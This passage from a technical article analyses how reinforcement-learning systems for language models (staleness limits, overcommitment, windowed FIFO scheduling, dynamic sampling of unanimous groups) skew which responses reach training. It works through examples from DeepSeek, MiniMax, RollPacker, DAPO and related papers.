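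*Seer* attributes this to a bias against long responses. In a separate test on a 72-billion-parameter model, partial rollouts produced noticeably fewer long responses than synchronous training did. But that test covered only five steps, and any run that postpones long responses should have too few at the start, because the first ones haven't arrived yet. The shortage should shrink if the system eventually finishes every response it starts. The reward experiment also can't distinguish length bias from staleness, since partial rollouts introduce both. A cleaner test would finish each response under the model version that started it, or keep the ages of the responses the same while changing the mix of lengths.

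Hu and colleagues ran roughly half of that test with DORA, which never mixes versions within a rollout and discards nothing. Over 100 steps, its training reward stayed close to that of synchronous training whether rollouts could be up to one or three versions old, although the model learned somewhat more slowly with the three-version limit. This suggests that age itself slows learning. But training reward depends on which rollouts reach the batch, so it is a less reliable measure than a score on a fixed set of prompts.

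### When the trainer takes what has finished

In asynchronous training, the mix of prompts in a batch also depends on how the system starts new work. The DeepSeek team tried three rules:

- Start several extra batches at the beginning, then add a full batch after each update. Training metrics swung violently.
- Start a new prompt whenever a whole group finishes. This stalled whenever groups were waiting for their last slow rollout.
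- Count finished rollouts wherever they come from, and start a new prompt once there are enough to match its group size. With groups of eight, any eight completions make room for a new prompt.

The team adopted the last rule, which keeps the number of running rollouts steady. The rule doesn't prevent the early excess of short sequences, so the system in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also needs early discards and a limit on running rollouts per dataset.

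The limit per dataset works because a dataset finishes rollouts at a rate equal to the number in progress divided by the time each takes. Suppose easy rollouts take 10 minutes and hard ones take 60. With 50 of each running, the easy dataset finishes five a minute and the hard one 0.83, so only one finished rollout in seven is hard. Running 14 easy and 86 hard rollouts makes the two rates roughly equal. If training then lengthens the hard rollouts to 120 minutes, the hard share falls to about a third under the same limits, so a limit that is right at the start can become wrong later. The limit also doesn't correct for differences in speed between responses within the same dataset, and DeepSeek itself calls the control indirect.

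*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on MiniMax's models, describes a problem that lasts longer. After the early run of easy tasks, a scheduler that takes whatever finishes first delivers the hard ones in clusters, which makes the updates oscillate. The report's remedy, windowed FIFO (first in, first out), is a compromise between taking rollouts in the order they started and taking them in the order they finish. Tasks wait in a queue of length $N$. The trainer may take any finished task in the first $W$ places of the queue, and the window moves forward only when the trainer has taken the task at the head.

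Take ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and a window of three. All start together. Task 1 takes 10 minutes and task 6 takes 12, while the others take between one and three minutes:

| Task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The window first covers tasks 0, 1 and 2. After one minute, tasks 2, 4 and 7 are done, but the trainer can take only task 2. After two minutes it takes task 0, and the window moves to cover tasks 1, 2 and 3. After three minutes it takes task 3. It then waits for task 1, even though five more tasks have finished further down the queue. At minute 10 it takes task 1, and the window moves to start at task 4, the first task the trainer has not yet used. The trainer takes tasks 4 and 5, the window moves to start at task 6, and the trainer takes tasks 7 and 8. Task 9 is one place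 beyond the window, so it waits until task 6 finishes at minute 12.

If the trainer uses batches of five, the three scheduling rules produce these results:

| Rule | First batch | Ready at | Second batch | Ready at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 0, **1**, 2, 3, 4 | 10 min | 5, **6**, 7, 8, 9 | 12 min |
| Window of three | 2, 0, 3, **1**, 4 | 10 min | 5, 7, 8, **6**, 9 | 12 min |
| First finished | 2, 4, 7, 0, 5 | 2 min | 9, 3, 8, **1**, **6** | 12 min |

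The bold numbers are the slow tasks. Taking the first tasks to finish puts both in the second batch, while the window puts one in each. Here, the window doesn't complete either batch sooner than strict order would. It would save time if tasks 1 and 3 swapped durations, because the trainer could leave task 3, now a slow one, for later and fill its first batch with tasks 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 after three minutes instead of ten. Both slow tasks would then be in the second batch.

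The window does limit how far a task can slip, because it cannot extend more than $W - 1$ places beyond a waiting task, so at most $W - 1$ later tasks can overtake it. Here the maximum is two, compared with nine if the trainer takes whatever finishes first. MiniMax recommends a window of 0.3$N$ and reports that it stays close to strict order while greatly reducing idle time. In a queue of 10,000 tasks, however, that window lets up to 2,999 later tasks overtake a slow one. With batches of 1,000 tasks, the slow one can arrive about three batches late.

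DeepSeek and MiniMax run some of the largest publicly described training systems, and both independently report the same skew, which is good evidence that it happens. Their reports are weaker evidence of how much harm the skew does or how well the remedies work, because neither company reports a comparison with and without the remedies. MiniMax also rewards its agents for finishing quickly, so a shift towards shorter rollouts could come from the reward as well as the schedule.

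### How a staleness limit turns deferral into exclusion

A system that can postpone a rollout indefinitely may train on very old data, so most asynchronous systems limit staleness. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report on Alibaba's ROLL Flash system, calls the system's limit the asynchronous ratio.

When a rollout reaches the limit, the system can either make the trainer wait or leave the rollout out. DORA waits. Its range of permitted versions moves forward only after every rollout from the oldest version has reached the trainer, so the limit costs time but loses no data. If a system discards the rollout instead, deferral has become exclusion, and the rule has a precise effect on inclusion probability. Suppose the model receives an update every $u$ minutes, the limit is $K$ updates, and rollouts start at random moments and go to the trainer as soon as they finish. A rollout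 that takes $D$ minutes then has the inclusion probability

$$w(D) = \begin{cases} 1 & D \le Ku \\ K + 1 - D/u & Ku < D < (K+1)u \\ 0 & D \ge (K+1)u \end{cases}$$

With an update every five minutes and a limit of two updates, every rollout under 10 minutes is kept and every rollout over 15 minutes is discarded. Retrying the prompt doesn't help if the response needs 20 minutes, because the new attempt will also exceed the limit. If the developer buys faster hardware for the trainer and updates come every two and a half minutes, the cut-off falls to between 5 and 7.5 minutes, so the same limit excludes rollouts it used to admit.

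DeepSeek's masking of stale tokens keeps the end of a long rollout but discards the beginning. If six successive versions of the model write equal parts of a 30-minute rollout, and the last version is still current when training starts, the first three parts are too old under the example's limit. Training then skips the first half of the response, where the model may have chosen its approach, and uses only the second half, where it carried that approach out.

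A developer may not need much staleness to gain most of the speed. Lu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the time per step in asynchronous training, assuming the best division of processors between generation and training. To calculate the limit, they divide the longest generation time by one plus the asynchronous ratio, then add the average work per processor. If the average work is 10 minutes and the longest rollout takes 30, the limit is 40 minutes with a ratio of zero, 25 with a ratio of one and 17.5 with a ratio of three. Raising the ratio to nine lowers it only to 13. In their experiments, too, a small ratio was often enough for nearly the full speed-up. This helps a system that waits for its oldest rollouts, but in a system that discards them, a small ratio means a shorter cut-off.

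### Moving the work instead of postponing it

Some rollouts finish late because they start late. *Seer* examined the last 5 per cent of rollouts to finish in one synchronous step for a 72-billion-parameter model. These rollouts were long, but they had also started, on average, only after 42 per cent of the generation time had passed. GPU memory was full, so the system had made them wait or had interrupted them. Postponing such rollouts to another step treats a delay caused by scheduling as if the response itself had caused it.

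*Seer* removes much of this delay within the step. It first generates one response from each group to estimate how long the others will be, then prioritizes the groups likely to be long. It also generates each response in short stretches, after which it can move the response to a less busy machine. The stored results of earlier computation move with it, so the new machine doesn't have to process the text again. Like the method from He and colleagues, *Seer* predicts several tokens ahead, but it bases the predictions on other responses in the same group.

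Every rollout stays in its batch, and the current model generates all of them. On three large workloads, the system generated 44 to 104 per cent more tokens per second than veRL and cut the time spent on the last tenth of rollouts by 72 to 94 per cent. Its reward curve stayed close to veRL's throughout the 100-step comparison in which partial rollouts fell behind. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the system was 43 per cent faster than partial rollouts, partly because that method requested twice as many responses, which worsened the memory shortage. The batch still has to wait for its longest response, so some idle time remains.

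## Starting more than needed and keeping the first to finish

Overcommitment means starting more work than a batch needs and keeping whatever finishes first. It can apply to prompts, to the responses to each prompt, or to both, as in RollPacker's short rounds. If a batch needs $P_0$ prompts with $R_0$ responses each, the system starts $\eta_P P_0$ prompts and $\eta_R R_0$ responses to each. Gao and colleagues set both factors to 1.25 by default. A factor of $\eta$ leaves out a share $1 - 1/\eta$ of what the system starts, or a fifth at each level with these defaults.

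With the default batch, a short round starts 10 responses for each of 160 prompts, or 1,600 in total. The trainer receives 8 responses for each of 128 prompts, or 1,024. The other 576 include 320 from the 32 slow prompts, which go into the queue for a long round. The remaining 256 come from the 128 prompts that finished on time, each of which had two responses still running when its eighth was complete.

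The method never returns to those 256 responses. The diagram in the published paper labels aborting a response separately from aborting a prompt and queueing it, and only whole prompts enter the queue. The preprint by Gao and colleagues likewise describes the extra responses as a way to discard long ones. A prompt that has already supplied eight responses doesn't need to be queued, so the model doesn't answer it again in the long round. The guarantee that no prompt is permanently excluded therefore doesn't cover the different ways of answering a prompt.

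Discarding two responses per prompt lets the round finish sooner, but it doesn't change how many prompts enter the queue, because the prompt factor fixes that number at 32 per short round. Suppose each response has an independent 5 per cent chance of being very long. If a prompt needs all eight of its responses, 34 per cent of prompts are slow, or about 54 of the 160. The round can leave only 32 prompts behind, so it has to wait for some of the slow ones. If each prompt needs only the first eight of ten responses to finish, only about 1 per cent of prompts are slow, and the round can normally leave all of them behind.

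### Ten started, eight kept

Suppose a model writes ten responses to a prompt, seven with a quick method and three with a slow one, and every slow response takes longer than every quick one. If only the first eight to finish are kept, they will be the seven quick responses and one slow one. The slow method's share falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

The group average also changes, and the direction depends on which slow responses are correct. In every row of the table below, three of the seven quick responses are correct. The push is the sum of the slow responses' advantages divided by the number of responses in the group. The advantages leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

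| The three slow responses | Average of all ten | Average of the eight kept | Push towards the slow method, all ten | Push towards the slow method, eight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.120 | +0.063 |
| All wrong | 0.30 | 0.375 | −0.090 | −0.047 |
| Two correct, one wrong; the wrong one finishes first | 0.50 | 0.375 | +0.050 | −0.047 |
| One correct, two wrong; the correct one finishes first | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.020 | +0.063 |

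When the slow responses all have the same outcome, training still pushes the model in the right direction, but about half as strongly. In the first row, the surviving slow response gets slightly more credit (0.5 instead of 0.4) because the average has dropped, but this doesn't make up for the loss of the other two. In the last two rows, training pushes the model in the wrong direction, because the only response left to represent the method is atypical of it.

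Unlike a fixed deadline, overcommitment always drops two responses out of ten, whether all ten take nearly the same time or nine of them are slow. As a result, it removes a larger share of a slow method's responses when the model seldom uses that method. Suppose the model uses the slow method for 10 per cent of its responses, independently each time. Averaged over many groups, only 1 per cent of the first eight finishers are slow. If the model uses the method 30 per cent of the time, the share is 15 per cent, and if it uses it 80 per cent of the time, the share is 75 per cent. A careful, slow method that the model has only begun to use could almost disappear from the training data before it earned any reward.

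RollPacker's long rounds recover little of this loss. They keep every response, but only one prompt in five goes through them. If all prompts behave alike and the queue draws at random from the groups still waiting on a slow response, the long rounds raise the share of slow responses from 1 to 2 per cent in the first case and from 15 to 16 per cent in the second. Real prompts differ, and those that nearly always produce slow responses are the most likely to reach a long round, so slow responses are lost mainly from prompts that the model answers in more than one way.

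Some published measurements suggest that slower responses, which tend to be longer, are more often wrong. *R²PO* (2026) reports that on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, a model trained with GRPO averaged 212 tokens for correct answers and 295 for wrong ones. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) deliberately makes the same selection, keeping the shortest eight of 16 or 24 responses to encourage brevity. It also sorts a GRPO-trained model's responses into four equal bands by length. From shortest to longest, accuracy was 83, 85, 65 and 60 per cent on hard problems, and 33, 31, 25 and 17 per cent on very hard ones.

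These figures suggest that the first responses to finish will usually score better than the full group. Dropping the longest quarter would raise average accuracy on the hard problems from 73 to 78 per cent. With a higher average, each remaining correct response gets less credit and each wrong one gets a larger penalty. But 60 per cent of the longest responses to hard problems were correct, so a system that drops them discards more correct responses than wrong ones. The bands also mix responses to different problems, which leaves the same uncertainty as SortedRL's comparison of length and score.

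### What the timing tests measured

Gao and colleagues tested the two factors separately and together, at three limits on response length. The table shows the average response generation time per step, in seconds, over a full cycle of short and long rounds.

| Setting | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overcommitment | 82 | 277 | 673 |
| Responses × 1.125 | 77 | 260 | 658 |
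| Responses × 1.25 | 71 | 232 | 655 |
| Responses × 1.5 | 54 | 115 | 265 |
| Prompts × 1.125 | 77 | 244 | 636 |
| Prompts × 1.25 | 72 | 169 | 259 |
| Prompts × 1.5 | 60 | 143 | 279 |
| Both × 1.25 | 47 | 88 | 170 |

At the longest limit, extra responses alone save almost nothing until the system starts twelve and discards four. According to the team, discarding only one or two responses to a difficult prompt still leaves a long one to wait for. Extra prompts help with fewer extras, but they also make long rounds more frequent, so a factor of 1.5 is slower than 1.25 at 32,000 tokens.

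The last row allows a rough estimate of how much time discarding responses saves. With the prompt factor already at 1.25, raising the response factor to 1.25 as well cuts generation time by another 34 to 48 per cent. A developer who started extra prompts but no extra responses per prompt would lose that saving, but would still generate responses up to 2.6 times as fast as with no overcommitment.

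For these settings, the team reports only generation time, with no figures for accuracy, the length of the responses that reached the trainer, or how the model solved problems. The paper's accuracy curves compare RollPacker with standard training but don't vary the factors. These gaps matter because the team advises developers to tune the factor with a short search, between about 1.1 and 1.4, during the first training steps. In the tests, a larger response factor was faster at every limit, so a search based on time alone would tend to favour discarding more responses. In the example where the model uses the slow method 30 per cent of the time, starting twelve responses and keeping eight would cut that method's share of the kept responses to under 6 per cent.

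Overcommitment adds little processor time, since generating a token takes nearly the same time in short and long rounds. But the extra responses need memory, and in tests on an 8-billion-parameter model the system interrupted responses up to 1.79 times as often in short rounds as in long ones. With each copy of the model confined to one GPU, a short round took 87 per cent as long as a long one, which removed most of the benefit. Spreading each copy over two GPUs shortened the short rounds by a quarter.

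### Overcommitting whole groups

A system can start more prompts than it needs without making responses to the same prompt compete to finish first. *TailSieve* (Xu, Lv et al., 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that always keeps the eight responses to a prompt together as a group. If a step needs 64 groups and eight prompts are left over from the previous step, the system starts 64 new groups and answers the eight leftover prompts from scratch on processors set aside for them. It trains on all eight of those groups and the first 56 new ones to finish, then carries the prompts from the last eight over to the next step. Every update therefore contains both quick and slow prompts, whereas RollPacker puts the slow ones in a separate batch.

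Suppose again that the model uses the slow method for 10 per cent of its responses and that the system postpones one prompt in five. The slow share of the training data falls to 8.5 per cent if the system waits for all eight responses to each prompt, and to 2 per cent if it instead starts ten and keeps the first eight to finish. If the model uses the slow method for 30 per cent of its responses and the system waits for all eight, the share barely changes.

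Xu and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions and with a fixed model, their scheme preserves the distribution of response lengths on average. For this to be exactly true, a prompt's second group must tend to be as long as the one the system abandoned. Judging by their data, it usually comes close. Differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation in response length. The length of a prompt's responses at one saved version of the model also predicted whether they would be among the longest at the next. Given one such prompt and one ordinary one, the prediction ranked them correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time. In training, the average lengths of the groups that reached the trainer stayed close to those under ordinary scheduling.

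The scheme generated responses up to 1.67 times as fast as spreading groups evenly over the processors did, and up to 2.59 times as fast when the system also guessed several tokens ahead. The models, hardware and baselines differ from RollPacker's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a system can speed up generation considerably without discarding individual responses from a group.

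### Backup workers, slow phones and short episodes

Engineers overcommitted work long before they trained language models this way. Chen, Pan and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary supervised training in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2017, extended from a 2016 workshop paper). Many machines (workers) each compute an update from a random sample of the data, and the system averages the updates. With 100 workers and no spares, the 98th update arrived within two seconds in 80 per cent of steps, but the last arrived that quickly in only 30 per cent, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. Chen, Pan and colleagues therefore started $N + b$ workers, used the first $N$ updates and dropped the other $b$.

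Dropping more updates shortens each step but leaves less data in it, so training needs more steps. For an image classifier, cutting the updates per step from 100 to 50 raised the number of steps from about 76,000 to 137,500. With 100 machines, Chen and colleagues estimated that training would be fastest using 96 updates per step and dropping four.

The only drawback there was a smaller batch. Every worker had the same amount of work, and the slow ones were delayed by failing hardware, competition for shared machines or interruptions by other jobs. These delays didn't depend on which images a worker had drawn, so the dropped updates were missing completely at random.

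In federated learning, many phones train a shared model, each on its own user's data, and send back updates instead of the data. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that in Google's system, 6 to 10 per cent of phones dropped out of a typical round. The server therefore usually selected 130 per cent of the phones it needed, which also let it discard stragglers. The paper notes that some phones are less likely than others to take part, for instance because their owners rarely have an unmetered connection. It says live tests of the finished models would reveal any resulting harm, and that none had appeared yet.

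*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) uses the term "survival bias" for the effect of closing a round early. The phones that report first tend to have faster processors, better connections and less data to process. A model that ranks content, for example, may learn too little from the most active users, whose phones take longer to finish training.

Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Papaya*, measured this bias at Meta. They used a population of nearly 100 million Android phones to train a model to predict the next word a person would type, and ran each experiment three times. Synchronous training with 30 per cent over-selection discarded the slowest phones in each round, which often held the most data. The table gives the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, after a million updates from phones.

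| Method | All users | Users at the 75th percentile of data volume | Users at the 99th percentile | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, waiting for every phone | 68.4 | 66.6 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
| Synchronous, with over-selection | 73.0 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 18.6 |
| Asynchronous | 57.3 | 55.7 | 38.5 | 18.3 |

Over-selection made training seven times as fast. It raised perplexity by 7 per cent overall, but by 53 per cent for the users with the most data, who lost all of the advantage they had when the server waited for them. Most of this damage would not show in an average score or in a quick look at which phones took part, because the distributions with and without over-selection never differed by more than 6.6 percentage points. Asynchronous training avoided the bias by letting slow phones report late, although part of its lead came from updating the model more often.

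By default, RollPacker discards a fifth at each level, a proportion similar to the 23 per cent of phones. The size of the harm doesn't carry over, because it depends on how strongly slowness is linked to whatever the model most needs to learn. In the phone experiment, slowness was linked to the amount of data a phone held, which stays the same from one round to the next. Developers can also test a finished model on the users left out of training. *Who Trains Matters* (2026) gives a warning that does apply to both settings. Even a perfect correction for who finishes each round trains for the wrong population if the group invited to take part was unrepresentative. Likewise, correcting for discarded responses would do nothing about kinds of problem missing from the prompts.

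The closest precedent comes from reinforcement learning itself, where researchers often run many copies of a game or simulation in parallel. Each complete run is called an episode, and its length depends partly on what the model does, as with a language model's response. The *Evaluation* page in the documentation for Syllabus, a library for designing training curricula, warns that saving the first ten results from parallel copies biases the scores towards short episodes, which probably earned less. In a game where surviving longer earns more points, this would make a good player look worse than it is.

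Two widely available libraries guard against the problem. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* sets in advance how many episodes each copy will run, so a copy that finishes early can't fill the places of slower ones. Imitation, a library for training models from demonstrations, keeps collecting after it has enough episodes, until every episode in progress has finished. It then shuffles them, because short episodes reach the list sooner and a later program might keep only the first part of it. Both methods require waiting for the longest episode, which overcommitment is meant to avoid.

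In an evaluation, the bias produces a wrong score, and rerunning the test properly corrects it. In training, the selected responses also change the model that generates the next batch. If one training step makes the slow method less likely, the model will use it less in the next batch. As the method becomes rarer, a smaller fraction of the responses that use it finish among the first eight.

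## Filtering prompts whose responses all score the same

Overcommitment leaves responses out because they are slow. Dynamic sampling leaves out whole groups because of their scores. It discards unanimous groups, whose responses all score the same, and draws new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups, which have at least one correct response and one wrong one. *DAPO* (2025), the paper that introduced the algorithm of that name, states the rule as a condition on the training objective:

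$$0 < \text{number of correct responses} < G$$

where $G$ is the group size.

### Which groups survive

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance that a group is mixed is

$$q(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Solve rate | Groups of 8 that survive | Groups of 16 that survive | Rollouts generated per surviving group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | 8 |
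| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 14 |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 104 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1,003 |

When successes are rare, the cost of one surviving group is about $1/p$ rollouts, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaC-GRPO*, point out.

Real training sets contain many prompts at both extremes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and finds that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59 per cent of groups were unanimous over 16,882 steps of an actual GRPO run on competition mathematics. The share rose from 54 per cent early in the run to 62 per cent late. Unanimous groups also occur outside mathematics, for example when a model refuses a harmful request in all eight responses.

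### Why discarding them can be harmless

Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update from a group with $k$ correct responses is exactly

$$U = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction that makes the correct responses more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. (As before, this ignores clipping.) If $k$ is zero or $G$, the update is zero.

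The neutrality of dynamic sampling follows in two lines. Let $Q$ be the share of all groups that are mixed, averaged over the whole prompt distribution. Unanimous groups contribute nothing, so the expected update per group without filtering is

$$g = Q\,\mathrm{E}[U \mid \text{mixed}] + (1-Q)\times 0$$

and the expected update per group with filtering is therefore

$$\mathrm{E}[U \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{g}{Q}$$

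Discarding and redrawing makes the expected update longer but doesn't turn it.

The filter changes the mix of prompts in the batch but not which groups contribute to the update. Suppose half of the prompts have a solve rate of 50 per cent and half have a solve rate of 1 per cent. Of 1,000 groups of each kind, 992 and 77 respectively survive, so the easier prompts supply 93 per cent of the filtered batch. In an unfiltered batch, the same 992 and 77 groups would have produced the entire update, because the other 931 would have contributed nothing to it.

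If 44 per cent of groups are filtered out, as with Big-Math, a system must generate about 229 groups to fill a batch of 128. An unfiltered batch of 229 groups would contain roughly the same 128 useful ones and give the same update, apart from its magnitude. Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups per step steady, which reduces noise but requires more rollouts.

### How much it helps

Published comparisons differ on the size of the benefit. According to Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, dynamic sampling accounted for more of DAPO's gain over GRPO in the original DAPO experiments than any of the algorithm's other changes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that removed one component at a time from ScaleRL, a recipe that includes zero-variance filtering. Most of the reduced versions reached a similar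 final reward, with the full recipe slightly ahead.

These findings can both be right, because a component can add a lot to a weak recipe and little to one whose other parts already keep training stable. The proof also suggests that a comparison at equal numbers of steps will favour the filter, because each filtered step uses more rollouts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which DAPO averaged 39.8 per cent across five mathematics benchmarks and GRPO 37.9 per cent, after 1,000 steps each. DAPO took 905 GPU hours and GRPO took 528. DAPO also differs from GRPO in ways other than the filter.

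### Where the proof stops applying

The proof assumes that groups whose responses all score the same contribute exactly nothing to the update, and that the groups replacing them are a fair sample of groups with mixed scores. Common design choices violate one assumption or the other.

Many systems add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty also applies to unanimous groups, where Yu and colleagues note that it is the only term that contributes to the update. If 44 per cent of groups are unanimous, refilling the batch makes the reward part of the update 1.8 times as strong, while the average penalty per group stays about the same. Filtering also removes the penalty from prompts that the model always or never solves. DAPO avoids this by removing the KL term, as *Comparative Analysis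 and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) tried applying the filter to the KL term and to a second term that encourages varied output. On hard problems this made training less unstable but didn't fully stabilise it, and dropping both terms was the most stable option.

When a reward has several parts, a filter that checks only one of them can discard groups whose total rewards differ. DAPO's reward combines correctness with a penalty for very long answers, but its filter checks only correctness. Suppose all eight responses are correct and one loses half a point for length. After division by the standard deviation, the long response would have an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. The filter discards this group because every answer is correct, so the length penalty has no effect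 on training here. Filtering on the total reward instead would keep the group.

When rewards are normalised across the batch, filtering out unanimous groups is safe if the system still subtracts each group's own average and takes only the standard deviation from the whole batch. Unanimous groups then contribute zero, and removing them raises the standard deviation, so the update grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{Q}$ instead of $1/Q$ and keeps its direction (if batches are large). If the system subtracts the batch average instead, each answer in a group of eight correct answers has an advantage of +0.4 when the batch averages 0.6, so filtering out the group discards a real signal.

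Fixed quotas change the direction of the update even when groups whose responses all score the same contribute nothing. If 80 per cent of mathematics groups and 20 per cent of code groups have mixed scores, and the developer requires half of each kept batch to be code, the system multiplies the mathematics update by 1.25 and the code update by 5. Code then counts for four times as much relative to mathematics as before. A system that resamples each prompt until it gets a mixed group has a quota of one group per prompt. It multiplies the update from a prompt with a 1 per cent solve rate by about 13, and hardly changes the update from one with a 50 per cent solve rate. A developer may want this extra weight on hard prompts, but it changes the training objective.

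Refilling the batch with whichever groups finish first brings back the selection by speed described in earlier sections. Suppose a batch needs 128 mixed groups, half of all prompts are slow, and half of the quick groups and half of the slow groups are mixed. If the system starts 256 groups, it needs every mixed one, and half of the batch is slow. If it starts 384, it has 96 quick mixed groups and 96 slow ones. It takes all the quick ones and only 32 slow ones, so the slow share drops to a quarter. The bias also changes during training even with fixed settings, because the surplus of mixed groups depends on how many groups the filter discards.

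The strictest form of filtering removes prompts permanently. Dynamic sampling drops a group for one step, and the prompt can come back later, but ScaleRL removes a prompt from all later passes through the data once its pass rate reaches 0.9. In groups of 16, a prompt with 15 correct responses would meet that threshold even though it still provides a training signal. A prompt can also meet the threshold by luck. If the model solves a prompt 80 per cent of the time, it has a 17 per cent chance of giving eight correct answers in a row.

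Removing prompts that look impossible is just as error-prone. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined 218 prompts that an earlier procedure had excluded because the model earned no reward on them in training. When they sampled 128 responses to each, the model solved 116 of the prompts at least once. They also estimate that if the hard prompts in their dataset were identified twice, independently, with eight rollouts per prompt each time, only 63 per cent of the prompts on at least one list would be on both. Raising that to 90 per cent would take about 242 rollouts per prompt. The damage to training may still be modest. Models trained under two removal rules, one discarding 5 per cent of the usable signal and the other 28 per cent, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, though the experiment was too small to establish that the rules are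 equivalent.

### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Dynamic sampling can identify a useless group only after the main model has generated its responses. Zhao and colleagues try to avoid that wasted computation with DEPO, which uses a small language model to predict how often the main model would answer each question correctly. The predictor learns from the rewards during training. It starts filtering after 100 steps, and from then on only prompts with a predicted solve rate between 0.2 and 0.8 go to the main model.

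The neutrality proof doesn't cover this filter. Even with perfect predictions, it would exclude prompts with a solve rate of 10 or 90 per cent, whose groups are mixed 57 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a discarded prompt might have produced a mixed group, and that filtering too aggressively lowers accuracy. Their best results came from discarding about 41 per cent of candidate prompts.

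Generation took 103 seconds per step with DEPO, compared with 192 with DAPO. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO's average score was 39.4 per cent, just below DAPO's 39.8. Replacing dynamic sampling with the predictor while keeping DAPO's other changes raised the score to 40.3, using the same 530 GPU hours as DEPO alone. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the dataset. The bias doesn't seem to reduce average accuracy much here, though we can't tell from averages what happened to the excluded prompts.

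Difficulty is hard to predict because the model keeps changing. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several existing predictors of difficulty with the failure rate in fresh groups of eight responses. Every predictor was off by more than 0.25 on average, or two responses in eight, while two fresh groups differed by about 0.17. The errors began to grow after about 40 training steps. Selecting prompts by predicted difficulty mostly made learning faster. Final accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 67.4 per cent with random selection and between 67.9 and 69.8 per cent with the various predictors.

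DARE itself replaces the cut-off with a sliding scale. It estimates a failure rate $\hat{d}$ from stored responses, giving more weight to those the current model would still be likely to write, and then samples prompts in proportion to

$$\bigl[\hat{d}\,(1-\hat{d})\bigr]^{\kappa/2}$$

where a larger $\kappa$ concentrates training on medium difficulty. Easy and hard prompts keep some chance of selection, which the team hopes will protect easy skills and keep hard problems in play. The formula does give zero to a prompt whose stored responses are all right or all wrong, so the protection depends on keeping the estimate away from 0 and 1. Sampling by a known formula has one advantage over a deadline, which is that a developer who wants to undo the bias knows what to divide by.

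### An asymmetry that cancels

Gan and colleagues argue that ordinary dynamic sampling is itself biased, and against the responses that matter most. Their theorem compares the average advantage of a response before and after filtering. For correct responses, filtering multiplies the average by $\alpha^+$, and for wrong ones by $\alpha^-$. If $m$ is the number of other responses in the group (seven in a group of eight), the two factors are

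$$\alpha^+ = \bigl(1-p^m\bigr)^{-1}, \qquad \alpha^- = \bigl(1-(1-p)^m\bigr)^{-1}$$

For a prompt with a 10 per cent solve rate and groups of eight, $\alpha^+$ is 1.00 and $\alpha^-$ is 1.92, so the average penalty on a wrong answer nearly doubles while the average credit for a correct one stays the same. The paper concludes that on hard prompts the filter teaches the model to avoid the wrong answers it has seen, when the model should be learning as much as it can from the rare correct ones.

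The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the filter also changes how many correct and wrong responses are left. The proof in the paper's appendix includes the probability needed to account for this change. A wrong response survives only if at least one of the other seven is correct, which has probability $1-(1-p)^{7}$, or exactly $1/\alpha^-$. The table shows what happens to 1,000 groups for the same prompt.

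| | All groups | Mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong responses | 7,200 | 3,756 |
| Average advantage of a correct response | +2.09 | +2.09 |
| Average advantage of a wrong response | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| Total for correct responses | +1,676 | +1,676 |
| Total for wrong responses | −1,676 | −1,676 |

The average penalty goes up because the filter removed 3,444 wrong responses whose penalty was zero. Correct answers rise from 10 to 18 per cent of the batch, which cancels out the higher average penalty. Refilling the batch then scales both totals by the same factor.

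Even so, the remedy that Gan and colleagues propose worked well. It doubles the advantages of correct responses when they make up less than half of a group. The average score across seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6 per cent with DAPO to 39.6 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 41.5 to 46.9 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. The share of problems solved at least once in repeated attempts also rose by about six points. Gan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method and report no repeated runs, but gains of about five points on both models are large.

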